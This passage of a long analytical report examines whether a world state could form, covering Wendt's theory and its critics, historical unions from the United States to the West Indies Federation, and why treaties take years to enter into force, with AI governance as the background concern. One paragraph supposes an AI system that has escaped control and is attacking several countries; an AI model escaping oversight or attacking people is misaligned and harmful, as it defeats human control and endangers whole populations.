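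The political scientist Timothy Burns makes a different objection to the concept of recognition in *What's Wrong With a World State* (Burns, 2015), a response to Wendt's later talk. He complains that scholars who follow Hegel interpret everything jihadists say as a demand for recognition, including their explicit arguments against democracy and freedom. Wendt does interpret al-Qaeda's campaign this way, as a struggle to protect Islamic civilisation from Western encroachment. If every grievance counts as a demand for recognition, the concept cannot help to predict which conflicts a world state would settle.

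### Why would the great powers join?

Wendt calls the great powers arguably the greatest hurdle to a world state, since they are less vulnerable than other states and benefit most from acting alone. In 2003 he argued that self-interest would still lead them to join eventually. He expected weaker states and armed groups to acquire more destructive weapons and keep demanding recognition, and middle-sized states to federate into new rivals, which would make accepting a common law safer for the great powers. But they could instead respond with better defences, or with treaties that stop such weapons from spreading, and both would require them to give up less sovereignty.

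Wendt's case had become largely moral by the time he gave a talk published as *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt, 2015). He still called a world state inevitable, but now thought that explaining why it would come required arguing that it was desirable. Liberals hold that everyone has the same basic rights, and democrats hold that people with power should answer to those they affect. A sovereign state that can kill foreigners without answering to them violates both principles. Wendt argued that people would find this contradiction harder and harder to live with once liberal democracy had spread everywhere.

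He conceded that nobody could force the United States to join. Americans would have to choose to, because they wanted respect that others gave freely. He also ruled out conquest, reasoning that if the United States could not take over the world at the height of its power, nobody else was likely to. He expected a world state to grow gradually and voluntarily, as the European Union had.

This version makes more assumptions than the original. It assumes that all the great powers become liberal democracies, and China has not. It also assumes that democratic voters will give up control over war for the sake of consistency, although they already tolerate immigration controls, which Wendt considers equally illiberal.

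Events since the talk have weakened some of its evidence. Wendt pointed to European integration and expected it to extend further into defence. Britain has since left the Union, and although the remaining members now cooperate more on defence, they still command their own forces. He also saw a tendency for great powers to seek United Nations approval before using force, as in the Gulf War, Bosnia and Libya, though he admitted that Kosovo and Iraq were exceptions. Russia did not seek approval before invading Ukraine in 2022, and it has since claimed to annex parts of the country. These events count against Wendt's claim that the trend was already visible, but they do not refute him, because he allows for setbacks.

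### Inevitability and human choice

Wendt uses "inevitable" in roughly the sense that a puppy inevitably becomes a dog. The puppy's structure rules out other outcomes unless disease or death intervenes, even though the puppy doesn't aim at adulthood. Explanations that refer to the end a process moves towards are called teleological. Wendt argues that anarchy keeps producing instabilities until states reach a stable arrangement, without claiming that the future causes the present.

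Wendt helped found constructivism, the school of thought that says states' interests and identities come from their interactions and shared ideas. His best-known slogan is that anarchy is what states make of it. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon (2005) objects that, if so, states might never turn anarchy into a world state. Shannon argues that, for a constructivist, history can move backwards as well as forwards, and a world state is possible but not inevitable.

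Wendt had partly anticipated the charge. In 2003 he wrote that people choose among many ways of reaching a world state, and that states which lose the freedom to make war gain the ability to act together. In his reply to Shannon, he adds that teleological thinking makes people aware of how their daily actions help or hinder the outcome, and gives them hope of reaching it. That may be a good reason to believe a world state will form, but it isn't evidence that one will. Shannon's objection still holds for the outcome, because Wendt's theory treats every setback as temporary. But Wendt leaves the pace to human choice, so even if he is right that a world state will form, people's decisions could determine whether it does so by 2126.

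The theory is also hard to test. Wendt considers what would have followed if Germany, Italy and Japan had conquered the world. Either their subjects would have rebelled and restored anarchy, or the conquerors would have recognised their subjects and created a world state. He counts both outcomes as consistent with his view. He treats the long decline in the number of independent communities as evidence for a world state, but also the increase since 1945, because peoples must gain recognition before they can freely join something larger. That may be correct, but then the number of states could go up or down for centuries without counting against him. Wendt calls the argument a "scientific conjecture" and admits that no evidence available from inside history will be decisive.

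### Power, institutions and oceans

John Mearsheimer, another realist, denies that states are gradually coming to accept a higher authority. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), he argued that institutions largely reflect the distribution of power. Great powers create them to serve their own interests and ignore them when those interests change, so the number of institutions is a poor measure of how much authority stands above the great powers. The permanent members' veto in the Security Council fits this view.

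Wendt replied in 1995 that power means little until one knows how states regard each other. He pointed out that Americans worry more about five North Korean nuclear weapons than about five hundred British ones. This shows that friendship between states can be real and affect their behaviour. But Britain and the United States have not formed a common government despite their friendship, so Mearsheimer can grant the example and still doubt that such friendships will lead to a world state.

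In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer argued that oceans also prevent global conquest. Landing and supplying an army on the coast of a well-armed great power is so difficult that a state can at best dominate its own region, as the United States dominates the Americas. European empires could conquer territory overseas because their victims were far weaker. Missiles can easily cross an ocean and destroy a country, but a conqueror would still need people there to occupy and govern it.

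Mearsheimer allowed one exception, which he considered unlikely: a state with such nuclear superiority that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. Such a state would have a decisive strategic advantage. His claim about oceans is therefore an argument against conquest between rough equals, and it is much weaker if one side gains a large enough technological lead. It doesn't apply to a world government that states agree to create.

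### Deudney's alternative

Deudney agrees with Wendt that nuclear weapons have made separate states obsolete as providers of security, but he claims only that some wider organisation is probable. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he also rejects a central monopoly of force, because whoever controlled it could threaten everyone else, and states would exchange the dangers of anarchy for those of tyranny.

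He proposes instead that states bind one another. Each would accept limits on its own weapons in return for equal limits on the rest, along with inspections and other arrangements that make a sudden attack difficult. No central body would take over the weapons that states gave up. Deudney calls an order of mutual restraint like this a *negarchy*, to distinguish it from both anarchy and hierarchy. His main historical model is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The federal government had only a small army, the states had their militias, and the constitution divided authority so that neither could easily overpower the other. (The model ended in a civil war, from which the federal government emerged much stronger.)

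Mutual binding would amount to a world government only if it included some way to enforce the limits on the strongest members. Mutual binding would probably be easier to achieve than a world government, because a great power would accept restrictions that its rivals also accept, without submitting to anyone. Wendt's complaint about collective security applies here too, since a member could leave and rearm. How much that matters depends on how long rearming takes and whether others would notice. A state that had dismantled its nuclear arsenal would need fissile material, factories and time to rebuild it, which would give the others some warning.

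### From trade to government

Jebari and Adler give a different reason to expect political integration. They observe that trade grew from about 25 to about 63 per cent of world GDP in fifty years, while international institutions multiplied. They infer that a world system of governance, which they define loosely, could be in place within a few centuries.

The inference assumes that the trends will continue, which already looks doubtful for trade. The ratio had reached about 60 per cent by 2008, so nearly all the growth came in the first four decades. The inference also assumes that trade makes states willing to accept a common authority, but no level of trade is known to do this. If the world ratio kept growing at its average rate over those fifty years, about 1.9 per cent a year, it would reach roughly 160 per cent in another fifty, but this would imply nothing about political authority.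 The usual measure adds exports to imports, so it can exceed 100 per cent, and Singapore's is above 300 per cent without making Singapore any less sovereign.

Trade gives governments more to lose from war and more disputes that need common rules. But Britain and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914, and governments can also respond to dependence by trying to reduce it. The growth of institutions is more relevant, but much of it is in bodies that can coordinate states but not compel them. Jebari and Adler's estimate is reasonable for a dense network of cooperation, but it provides little support for expecting a government that could overrule the United States or China.

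### An eventual end point and a date

Wendt has lengthened his estimate of how long a world state will take to emerge. In a draft of January 2003, he guessed "within 100 years". The version published that December gives "100–200(?) years", which means 2103 to 2203. In the later talk he again gave 100 or 200 years, which means 2115 to 2215 if counted from 2015. Only the draft's range ends before 2126.

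He says each time that nothing in the argument depends on the guess, and he is right. The stages explain why states might keep moving in one direction, but they give no way to calculate how fast. His practical advice, however, does depend on timing. He urges governments to join international institutions early and get the best deal they can in the emerging order, and he admits that this makes sense only if a world state is not too far off. Because the theory doesn't establish that, a reader who accepts it still needs a separate reason to act on it now.

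Even if a world state is inevitable, it may be unlikely to form within the next century. Suppose that one is certain to form eventually and has the same chance of forming each year until it does. If the median wait is a thousand years, the chance that it forms within a hundred is 1 − 2^(−0.1), or about 7 per cent. The real chance would vary from year to year, but anyone arguing that a world state is likely by 2126 would still need reasons other than inevitability to expect a short wait.

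A world state could also form soon even if history doesn't end in one. Shannon's view that a world state is possible but not inevitable and Mearsheimer's exception for overwhelming nuclear superiority both allow for one this century. Wendt would expect a world state imposed by force to break up unless the conquerors came to treat their subjects as equals. He doesn't estimate how long the breakup would take, and even a short-lived world state could control AI during the years when control mattered most.

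## How have independent states merged before, and how long did it take?

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who once projected a world state for about 2300, divided theories of how states form into voluntary and coercive ones. In voluntary theories, communities give up their independence because they expect to gain from a common government, while in coercive theories somebody stronger forces them to. Carneiro (1970) argued in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* that history supports only the coercive kind. He defined a state as an independent political unit of many communities whose central government can collect taxes, draft people for work or war, and make and enforce laws. This definition helps in judging when a modern union has become a single state, because states often share a congress or a market for decades before any common body can tax them or command their troops.

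### Carneiro's case for force

The best-known voluntary theory is the historian Karl Wittfogel's, that farmers in dry regions merged their villages to build irrigation works too large for any one village. Carneiro replied that Wittfogel had the order of events wrong. In Mexico the first states seem to be older than large-scale irrigation, and in China existing states supplied the trained labour that built the great canals. People who hope for a world government often reason as Wittfogel did, assuming that states will merge if everyone would gain from managing some problem together, but even real gains may not be enough to make states merge.

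Carneiro argued that villages merged where the losers of a war had nowhere to go. In the Amazon basin, a defeated village could move to another part of the forest and stay independent. In the coastal valleys of Peru, the losers were hemmed in by sea, desert, mountains and eventually other villages, so they could stay only by submitting and paying tribute. Repeated wars merged villages into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into larger ones, until one ruler held a whole valley. Carneiro counted threats as force. The Incas, for example, had a policy of trying persuasion before they attacked, and a small neighbour usually gave in when an Inca army was nearby.

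Carneiro later changed his mind about how war led to chiefdoms. In *The Circumscription Theory* (2012), he proposed that most began as wartime alliances. Several villages put their warriors under one leader, who held the power of life and death over them until the fighting ended. As wars became more frequent, the leader used these powers more often, and warriors who had done well under him helped him keep them in peacetime. In this version, the villages entered the alliance largely by consent but later lost their independence to its commander.

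Carneiro still insisted that political units "never willingly surrender their sovereignty". A reply to him, *Political Integration without Warfare*, argues that integration can be consensual and sometimes begins with a voluntary confederation. But it also quotes D. Blair Gibson's conclusion that confederacies of chiefdoms, such as those of the ancient Celts, seem to have combined "coercion and volunteerism". Most modern unions also combine the two, so it matters who applied the force. If two states merge because a third threatens them both, Carneiro could cite the merger as support for his view, even though neither partner coerced the other.

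### Six attempts at union

The table dates each union from an early common institution to a central government that could raise its own revenue and command troops.

| Union | Time taken | Outside threat | Coercion among members | How alike the members were | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1774 to 1789, 15 years | Britain and Spain | Trade pressure on Rhode Island, then civil war in 1861–65 | Mostly shared language, law and religion; split over slavery | Survives |
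| Switzerland | 1815 to 1848, 33 years | Austria, France and Prussia, on and off | War against seven cantons in 1847 | Split by language and religion | Survives |
| Germany | 1834 to 1871, 37 years | France | Prussia defeated several members in 1866 and annexed some | Shared language, two main religions | Became a lasting national state |
| European Union | 1952 to now, 74 years and unfinished | Soviet Union, later Russia | None | Democracies with many languages and unequal incomes | Survives, but Britain left in 2020 |
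| United Arab Republic | 1955 to 1958, about 3 years | Israel, Iraq, Turkey and Western powers | None between the two states | Shared language and main religion; very unequal in size | Ended in 1961 |
| West Indies Federation | 1947 to 1958 to set up, without full powers | None | None | Shared official language, law and colonial past; very unequal in size | Ended in 1962 |

Twelve of the thirteen American colonies sent delegates to a common congress in 1774. Within a year Congress had an army but no power to tax, so it had to ask the states for money, and they often failed to pay. It needed every state's consent to charge an import duty, and Rhode Island refused in 1782. To keep a single state from blocking the Constitution, its drafters declared that it would take effect once nine states had ratified it. Rhode Island did not ratify it until May 1790, by two votes, after the Senate had passed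 a bill to cut off the state's trade.

The new US federal government could tax and raise troops from 1789. But *Designing Federalism* (Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova, 2004) notes that only the Civil War established that federal law overrides state law. By that stricter standard, the union took 91 years to form.

Switzerland formed a federal government only after a civil war, more than five centuries after its first cantons became allies in the late thirteenth century. France imposed a central government on the cantons in 1798, which lasted five years, and a treaty of 1815 restored a loose league with a Diet of cantonal envoys. In 1845 seven Catholic cantons formed a separate league, the Sonderbund, to protect themselves from the liberal and mostly Protestant majority. The Diet ordered them to dissolve it, and in November 1847 the Diet's army defeated them in under four weeks. About a hundred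 people died. In September 1848 the Diet adopted a federal constitution and declared it binding on all 22 cantons, although six and a half had rejected it (some cantons count as halves).

Germany is the clearest case of a union led by one dominant member. Prussia brought most of the German states into a customs union, the Zollverein, in 1834. Yet in 1866 Bavaria, Saxony, Hanover and Württemberg, all members of the Zollverein, fought for Austria against Prussia. Prussia won in seven weeks, annexed Hanover and several smaller states, and joined the rest of the north in a federation under the Prussian king. The southern states joined during the war with France in 1870–71. Even then Prussia made concessions, letting Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg keep semi-autonomous army units, as The Frumious Consortium's *Structuring the State by Daniel Ziblatt* (2019) mentions.

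The European Coal and Steel Community, from which the European Union grew, opened in 1952. It could charge a levy directly on coal and steel producers, a power few international bodies have had. Its six members signed a treaty for a common European army the same year, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954. The Union has since acquired an elected parliament, a currency and a court that gives European law priority over national law. Its budget is still only about 1 per cent of its members' combined income, and any new source of revenue needs every member's consent. No member has put its army under the Union's permanent command.

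Egypt and Syria merged much faster. They had agreed on a joint military command in 1955. On 11 January 1958, a group of Syrian officers flew to Cairo to negotiate a union, and the two governments announced it on 1 February. *Formation of the United Arab Republic* (Rezk, 2017) describes the officers as self-appointed and quotes the Syrian army chief, Afif al-Bizri, as saying that "No one wanted unity", not even the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Al-Bizri said nobody dared to oppose it, because the public would have torn their heads off. *United Arab Republic* describes the union as a vehicle for Egyptian dominance, and many Syrians soon came to see it that way. Syria left in September 1961 after a coup, and Nasser did not fight to keep it.

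Ten British colonies in the Caribbean formed the West Indies Federation in January 1958, eleven years after a conference took up the idea. Although they were not independent states, their leaders faced a similar choice about how much power to share. The federal government was barred from taxing incomes for its first five years and relied on contributions from the members. Jamaica, which had about half the population, voted to leave in 1961, partly because many Jamaicans expected to subsidise the smaller islands. The members were very similar, but they had no common enemy, and the federation collapsed in 1962.

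Once a crisis came, the successful mergers were quick. The Americans took less than two years from the opening of their constitutional convention to a working government, and the Germans took five from Prussia's victory. Most of the time before union passed under existing institutions that failed to get stronger. In all three successful cases, the founders overrode the arrangement they were replacing. The Americans ignored the rule of unanimity, the Swiss majority bound the minority to its decision, and Prussia declared the old German Confederation dissolved. In the 81 years since the United Nations was founded, the world has had no central body that can tax or command its own army. That doesn't rule out a sudden change, but these cases suggest it would take a crisis and a willingness to override holdouts.

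### How much a threat explains

William Riker, an American political scientist, argued in *Federalism* (1964) that federations begin as bargains with a military purpose. The politicians who offer the bargain want to control more territory without conquering it. Those who accept want protection from an outside threat or a share in the gains from aggression. Riker called federalism "the main alternative to empire" for bringing large areas under one government (quoted in Filippov and colleagues).

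The six cases fit Riker's condition fairly well. The three successful federations all had dangerous neighbours, while the West Indies had none. The Swiss case is weaker support than it looks, because foreign powers had threatened the cantons for centuries without producing a federation, and the constitution of 1848 came when revolutions at home were keeping those powers busy. Riker's condition also leaves out the obvious alternative of an alliance, which gives states that fear an enemy much of the protection of a federation and lets them keep their own armies.

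Western Europe chose to defend itself through an alliance rather than a shared army. France proposed a European army in October 1950, four months after the outbreak of the Korean War raised fears of a Soviet attack. By the time the French parliament rejected the plan in August 1954, Stalin was dead, the fighting in Korea had stopped, and American troops were defending Western Europe through NATO. The Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did not revive the plan. According to Persuasion's *Out of Many, One Europe*, even this threat has not given Europeans a deeper sense of common purpose. In 2025 the European Union agreed to lend its members up to 150 billion euros for weapons, but these were for their own national forces.

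In *Uniting States*, Parent (2011) offers a narrower theory that tries to explain when an alliance is not enough. He describes unions as "balancing coalitions of last resort". According to Schwartz (2019), in *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*, Parent's theory requires an outside threat severe enough to justify giving up independence, but not so overwhelming that joining forces would be useless. The threat must also look permanent and endanger the partners about equally, because a safer state would have less reason to join. A crisis must then make the need for union obvious, and leaders must win over the people whose support they need, through the press, the army or control of who takes part in the negotiations.

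Parent's book studies only four unions, those of the United States, Switzerland, Sweden with Norway, and Gran Colombia. Two of them broke up, Gran Colombia by 1831 and Sweden and Norway in 1905. Sweden had invaded Norway a few months before their union in 1814, which makes it a questionable example of a voluntary union. If these are the best cases in modern history, voluntary union between states is very rare and often doesn't last.

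Schwartz thinks Parent wrongly left out the United Arab Republic, the union of Egypt and Syria. Parent treats a union between a large state and a small one as coerced, but Syria, the smaller state, asked for this one. Country Studies' *United Arab Republic* reports that Nasser was reluctant to take on a troubled Syria and agreed only after a Syrian delegation convinced him of the communist danger there. Syria had had four military coups in the previous nine years. The Baath Party, which shared power in Damascus, knew that Nasser would abolish all parties, but expected the communists to suffer most and hoped for a special role for itself. So fear of domestic rivals and personal ambition helped produce the union, along with foreign threats.

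This refutes Parent's claim that only outside threats lead states to unite. It is weaker evidence against using his conditions to explain which unions survive. Egypt was safer than Syria and could demand harsh terms, and resentment of those terms helped to break up the union after three and a half years.

### Capable governments and different preferences

Prussia and Piedmont each dominated the union they created, but only Piedmont, which united Italy in 1859–61, abolished the other governments. *Rethinking The Origins of Federalism* (Ziblatt, 2011) traces the difference to the capacity of the member governments. Most German states had parliaments and officials who could collect taxes and keep order, so Prussia could leave these jobs to them. The southern Italian kingdom collapsed when Garibaldi invaded with a small army of volunteers, and Piedmont ended up governing the south directly. Unification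 took about two years, but the new Italian state took far longer to control its territory. It spent much of the 1860s fighting rebels in the south, with around 100,000 troops there at the peak.

On Ziblatt's account, a world federation would be easier to run where member governments work well. But the most capable governments are also the best able to resist the centre. Bavaria joined the German Empire after losing a war to Prussia, which had about 60 per cent of the new empire's people. No state today has a comparable share of the world's population or output. China and India each have about 17 or 18 per cent of the population, and the United States produces about a quarter of the output. A state would need some advantage other than size to unify the world as Prussia unified Germany.

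The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore approach union as a problem of cost. In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), they place the world's people evenly along a line of length 1, where people close together want similar policies. Each country has a government at its midpoint. A government costs *k* to run whatever the country's size, and someone at distance *d* from it loses *c* × *d* because its policies suit that person less well. In *N* equal countries the average distance is 1/(4*N*), so with total population set at 1, the total cost is

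C(N) = kN + c/(4N).

More countries mean more governments to pay for, but each government suits its people better. If *k* is the cost of running one government and *c* measures the cost to people of a government that suits them poorly, the total cost is lowest when the number of countries is about ½√(*c*/*k*). If *c* is 10,000 times *k*, the best number is 50. One world government costs *k* + *c*/4 and two cost 2*k* + *c*/8, so one is best only if *k* is greater than *c*/8. The economists also find that if people can vote on borders, there will be roughly 40 per cent more countries than is best, because people far from the centre want to leave and don't count the cost to everyone else.

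Their model casts doubt on whether trade leads to political union. Without international trade, a small country's firms have only a small market, but free trade lets them sell everywhere, so the country loses less by staying small. Peace has a similar effect because a small country then has less need for a large army. The Jamaicans who voted to leave the West Indies Federation could expect to trade with the world on their own.

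The model explains Europe less well. Defence offers large savings from scale, so the model implies that Europeans should have pooled it early, but they began with coal and steel and still keep separate armies. The model considers only costs and preferences, which leaves out the problem of trust that Wendt and Deudney raise. A written constitution would not solve that problem because, as Filippov and colleagues point out, its clauses cannot enforce themselves.

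### A union with nobody outside it

A world union would have no foreign enemy. Riker's and Parent's theories could explain how the world's states might combine into two or three hostile blocs, each afraid of the others, but not why the last two blocs would agree to merge, since neither would have a third party to fear. One bloc could still conquer the other or frighten it into submission, so the lack of an outside enemy is mainly a problem for a union formed by agreement.

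A world union would also have the most diverse membership possible. John Jay, arguing for the American Constitution in 1787, described a people with the same ancestors, language and religion who had fought side by side in a long war. His description left out many Americans, including all who were enslaved, but no one could make a similar claim about the whole world. Average incomes in the richest countries are more than fifty times those in the poorest. Only about one person in six lives in a high-income country, so if every vote counted equally, people in those countries would be a minority in a union that could tax them. The United States and China also disagree about whether governments should face competitive elections, which makes it hard to say how they would choose a shared government.

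The European Union has faced a milder form of this difficulty. Streeck (2025) argues in *Overextended* that the EU expanded its territory and functions so quickly that it became too diverse to hold together, and that its leaders ignored this even after Britain left. The EU has survived such predictions so far, but it has never asked its 27 fairly similar democracies to give up their armies. A world state would ask something close to that of about two hundred much less similar countries.

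Switzerland suggests a partial solution. The Swiss spoke four languages and had just fought a religious war when they agreed on a federation that left schools, churches and most taxes to the cantons. In Alesina and Spolaore's terms, the best number of governments can differ by task. People everywhere disagree about education, but hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, so a single world authority could be best for preventing one even if it would be a bad way to run schools. This is a reason to prefer a limited federation to a world state, but it doesn't explain how the members would come to trust the federation.

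### Could a shared danger replace the enemy?

Supporters of world government often answer that a common danger could unite states as a common enemy would. There is some evidence for this in three cases where part of the danger came from the members themselves. Syria's leaders sought a union partly because they feared a movement inside their own country. The American founders feared Britain and Spain, but they also feared that separate states would end up fighting one another as Europeans did. An essay from the Hoover Institution compares the American union to the European project, since both had to guard against anarchy as well as despotic central power. The French government proposed the Coal and Steel Community to make another war with Germany impossible.

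A dangerous technology still creates different incentives for states than an enemy army does. A small state that refuses to join its neighbours against an invader may be conquered, so it has a selfish reason to join. A state that refuses to restrain its AI companies may gain an advantage over those that do, and it still benefits from their restraint. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* calls the general form of this difficulty the "collective action problem". An alliance against an army can also do without a few members, whereas an agreement to stop a technology can fail if one capable country stays out.

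AI is a mixed case under Parent's conditions. The danger may well be permanent, but its severity is disputed, so governments that accept the same evidence of progress can disagree about whether the danger justifies giving up any independence. Most importantly, they may not see themselves as equally exposed. The government that is ahead can hope to control the technology and use it, much as Egypt had less reason to want union than Syria did. The countries furthest behind have the most reason to want a common authority but the least power to create one. Nuclear weapons also posed a shared but uneven danger when only one country had them.

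An AI system that had escaped control and was attacking several countries would be much closer to an ordinary enemy. No government could expect to profit from it, and each would be safer if the others helped to fight it. Such an attack might produce an emergency alliance quickly, and, as in Carneiro's revised theory, whoever commanded the alliance might keep some of that power afterwards. But under Parent's condition about severity, the threat would have to be bad enough to make the great powers accept a common command and still weak enough for that command to defeat it.

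## Why do international institutions take so long to gain power?

The United Nations went from a draft plan to a treaty in force in fourteen months. Governments agreed in 1993 to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear testing, and the resulting treaty has still not entered into force. Urgency explains part of the difference, because diplomats wrote the UN Charter in the last year of a world war. More depends on whether the states whose consent is required want the treaty. When those states moved fastest, they also made sure that the new arrangement could not coerce them.

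### From proposal to effect

A treaty has to pass through several stages, and someone can stop it at each one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, has had difficulty at most of these stages.

Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later* that the UN General Assembly voted unanimously on 19 November 1993 to give the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva the mandate to negotiate the treaty, and talks opened in January 1994. Some treaties never get beyond this point. In 1995 the same conference agreed a mandate for a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, but work on the ban has still not got past preliminary talks.

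The next stage is adoption, which the United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* describes as the formal act that settles the treaty's form and content. The Geneva conference works by consensus, so India was able to block the test ban in August 1996. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and it was adopted on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

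That bypassed India's objection in Geneva, but the treaty could enter into force only after 44 named states with nuclear technology, including India, had ratified it. It opened for signature two weeks later. Signing a treaty mostly expresses an intention to join, while ratification, usually after a vote in a national parliament, makes it binding. President Clinton signed for the United States on the first day, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

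By the end of August 2026, 179 states had ratified the nuclear test ban treaty, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). It still lacked nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

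The treaty has affected behaviour anyway. Countries have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. A preparatory commission in Vienna already runs over 90 per cent of a planned network of 337 monitoring sites and laboratories, and Russia still sends data from the 32 on its territory. But the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. In November 2026 the commission's head, Robert Floyd, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that about 250 experts were in Namibia to rehearse such an inspection.

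The Pandemic Agreement has stalled between adoption and signature. The World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025 but left out an annex on how countries share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. Countries need that annex before they can sign or ratify the agreement (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). Richer countries want anonymous access to genetic sequences, while poorer ones fear they would then be handing over their data with no guarantee of vaccines (Hindustan Times, *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*).

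In September 2026, negotiators working on the WHO pandemic agreement were still discussing what "pathogen with pandemic potential" means. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush. Negotiators now aim to finish by May 2027. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications. If these take two years, it will enter into force in 2029, more than nine years after the start of COVID-19, the pandemic that prompted it.

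### The slowest necessary state

No state has to join a treaty, so a treaty that depends on particular states must wait for the last of them. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each state ratifies after a random wait with an average of *μ* years, is equally likely to do so in any month until then, and pays no attention to the others. The expected wait for all of *m* named states is

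μ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m),

and the expected wait for any *k* states out of *n* is

μ(1/n + 1/(n−1) + … + 1/(n−k+1)).

If states ratify a treaty independently and take five years on average, a treaty that needs any 60 of the 193 members of the United Nations would have enough ratifications after a little under two years. A treaty that needs five named states would take about 11 years, and one that needs 44 named states about 22. The High Seas Treaty, which needed any 60 ratifications, got them in two years.

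Real states pay attention to one another, which can speed up ratification or delay it. The Outer Space Treaty could not take effect until the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all ratified it, and they did so within nine months because they had wanted it from the start. But rivals can also wait for each other indefinitely, as the nuclear powers have over a test ban. The model also leaves out states that never intend to ratify. If even one of 44 required states is like this, the treaty never takes effect.

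Domestic law adds more people who can block an agreement. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always defeat it, and those 34 could come from states with less than a tenth of the country's population. President Wilson did more than anyone to create the League of Nations, but the Senate kept the United States out. In the final vote, in March 1920, 49 senators were in favour and 35 against, seven votes short of two-thirds. The Senate's veto causes no delay when nobody wants to use it. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer by 83 votes to none, six months after the protocol was adopted.

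States are most careful about giving up powers they cannot take back. A government that joins a weak organisation can leave if it regrets joining, and most treaties set out how. A world government would have to prevent its members from leaving, or at least the strongest ones. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1998 that states have reason to bargain harder over an agreement they expect to last. A small concession matters little in a five-year deal but a great deal in a permanent one, so it can be worth holding out for years. On this reasoning, governments would bargain hardest over a world constitution.

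One way round this is to begin with a trial period. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. Its members made it permanent in 1995, but they kept the right to withdraw at three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

### Amending the UN Charter

Article 108 of the UN Charter requires two-thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment and two-thirds of UN members (129 of 193) to ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. An amendment to end the veto would therefore need ratification by each of the five states that would lose it.

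Under Article 109 of the UN Charter, two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call a general conference to review the whole Charter, and no permanent member can veto that decision. But any changes the conference proposed would take effect only if two-thirds of UN members ratified them, including all five permanent members of the Council. In 1955 the Assembly decided in principle to hold such a conference "at an appropriate time", but it has never held one.

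Member states have enlarged the Security Council once. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, the General Assembly voted on 17 December 1963 to expand the Council from 11 members to 15, and the change took effect on 31 August 1965, only 20 months after the vote. The proposal itself was much older. The Soviet Union had resisted any amendment since 1956 because the government in Taiwan held China's seat and Moscow wanted Beijing to have it.

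Of the UN Security Council's five permanent members, only China (then represented by Taiwan) voted to enlarge the council. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five ratified the change within two years. By then the newly independent states of Africa and Asia made up a large part of the UN's membership, and probably none of the five wanted to be the one that shut them out. Agreeing also posed little threat to their power, because all the new seats were temporary.

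Enlargement changed the voting arithmetic slightly. The old Council needed seven votes out of 11 and had only six elected members, so the elected members could not pass anything on their own. The new one needs nine out of 15 and has ten elected members, who can win a procedural vote against all five permanent members. The permanent members kept their veto on everything else. The amendment made the Council more representative but gave it no new power over them.

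When states amended the UN Charter in 1963, they overlooked the rule for calling a review conference, which still referred to seven members of the Security Council instead of nine. Correcting that number took another amendment, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1965 and which came into force two and a half years later, in June 1968. The Charter has not been amended in the 53 years since September 1973, when a second enlargement of the Economic and Social Council took effect.

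States could also found a new organisation instead of amending the Charter, as they did when the United Nations replaced the League. The American founders similarly avoided Rhode Island's veto. But a new organisation that starts without a great power has no authority over that power.

### What separates fast treaties from slow ones?

The table counts from the first formal step towards each treaty, which is partly a matter of judgement.

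| Treaty or body | First step | Adoption | Entry into force | Time taken | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Great powers begin drafting, August 1944 | June 1945 | October 1945 | 1 year 2 months | 193 members |
| Outer Space Treaty | Rival American and Soviet drafts, June 1966 | December 1966 | October 1967 | 1 year 4 months | Over 110 parties, with all the main space powers |
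| Montreal Protocol | Talks open, December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month | Every UN member belongs |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months | About 180 members |
| High Seas Treaty | UN working group meets, February 2006 | June 2023 | January 2026 | About 20 years | 100 parties; first conference due in January 2027 |
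| Law of the Sea Convention | Malta's proposal, November 1967 | April 1982 | November 1994 | 27 years | About 170 parties, without the United States |
| Test-ban treaty | Mandate, November 1993 | September 1996 | Not yet | 33 years so far | 35 of the 44 required states |
| Pandemic Agreement | Mandate, December 2021 | May 2025 | Not yet | 5 years so far | Not open for signature |

Choosing different starting dates would narrow the gap a little, because the Outer Space Treaty repeated much of a 1963 UN declaration and the Montreal Protocol built on a 1985 framework convention. The eight cases are also well known rather than a random sample of treaties, so they can suggest causes but not how common each outcome is.

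The number of states does not explain the difference in speed, because nearly every country eventually joined some of the agreements that took effect quickly. Requiring particular states to join does not explain it either. The UN Charter could not take effect without all five permanent members, but they had agreed on its main terms before most other states saw a draft. The test-ban treaty, however, let states that opposed it block it.

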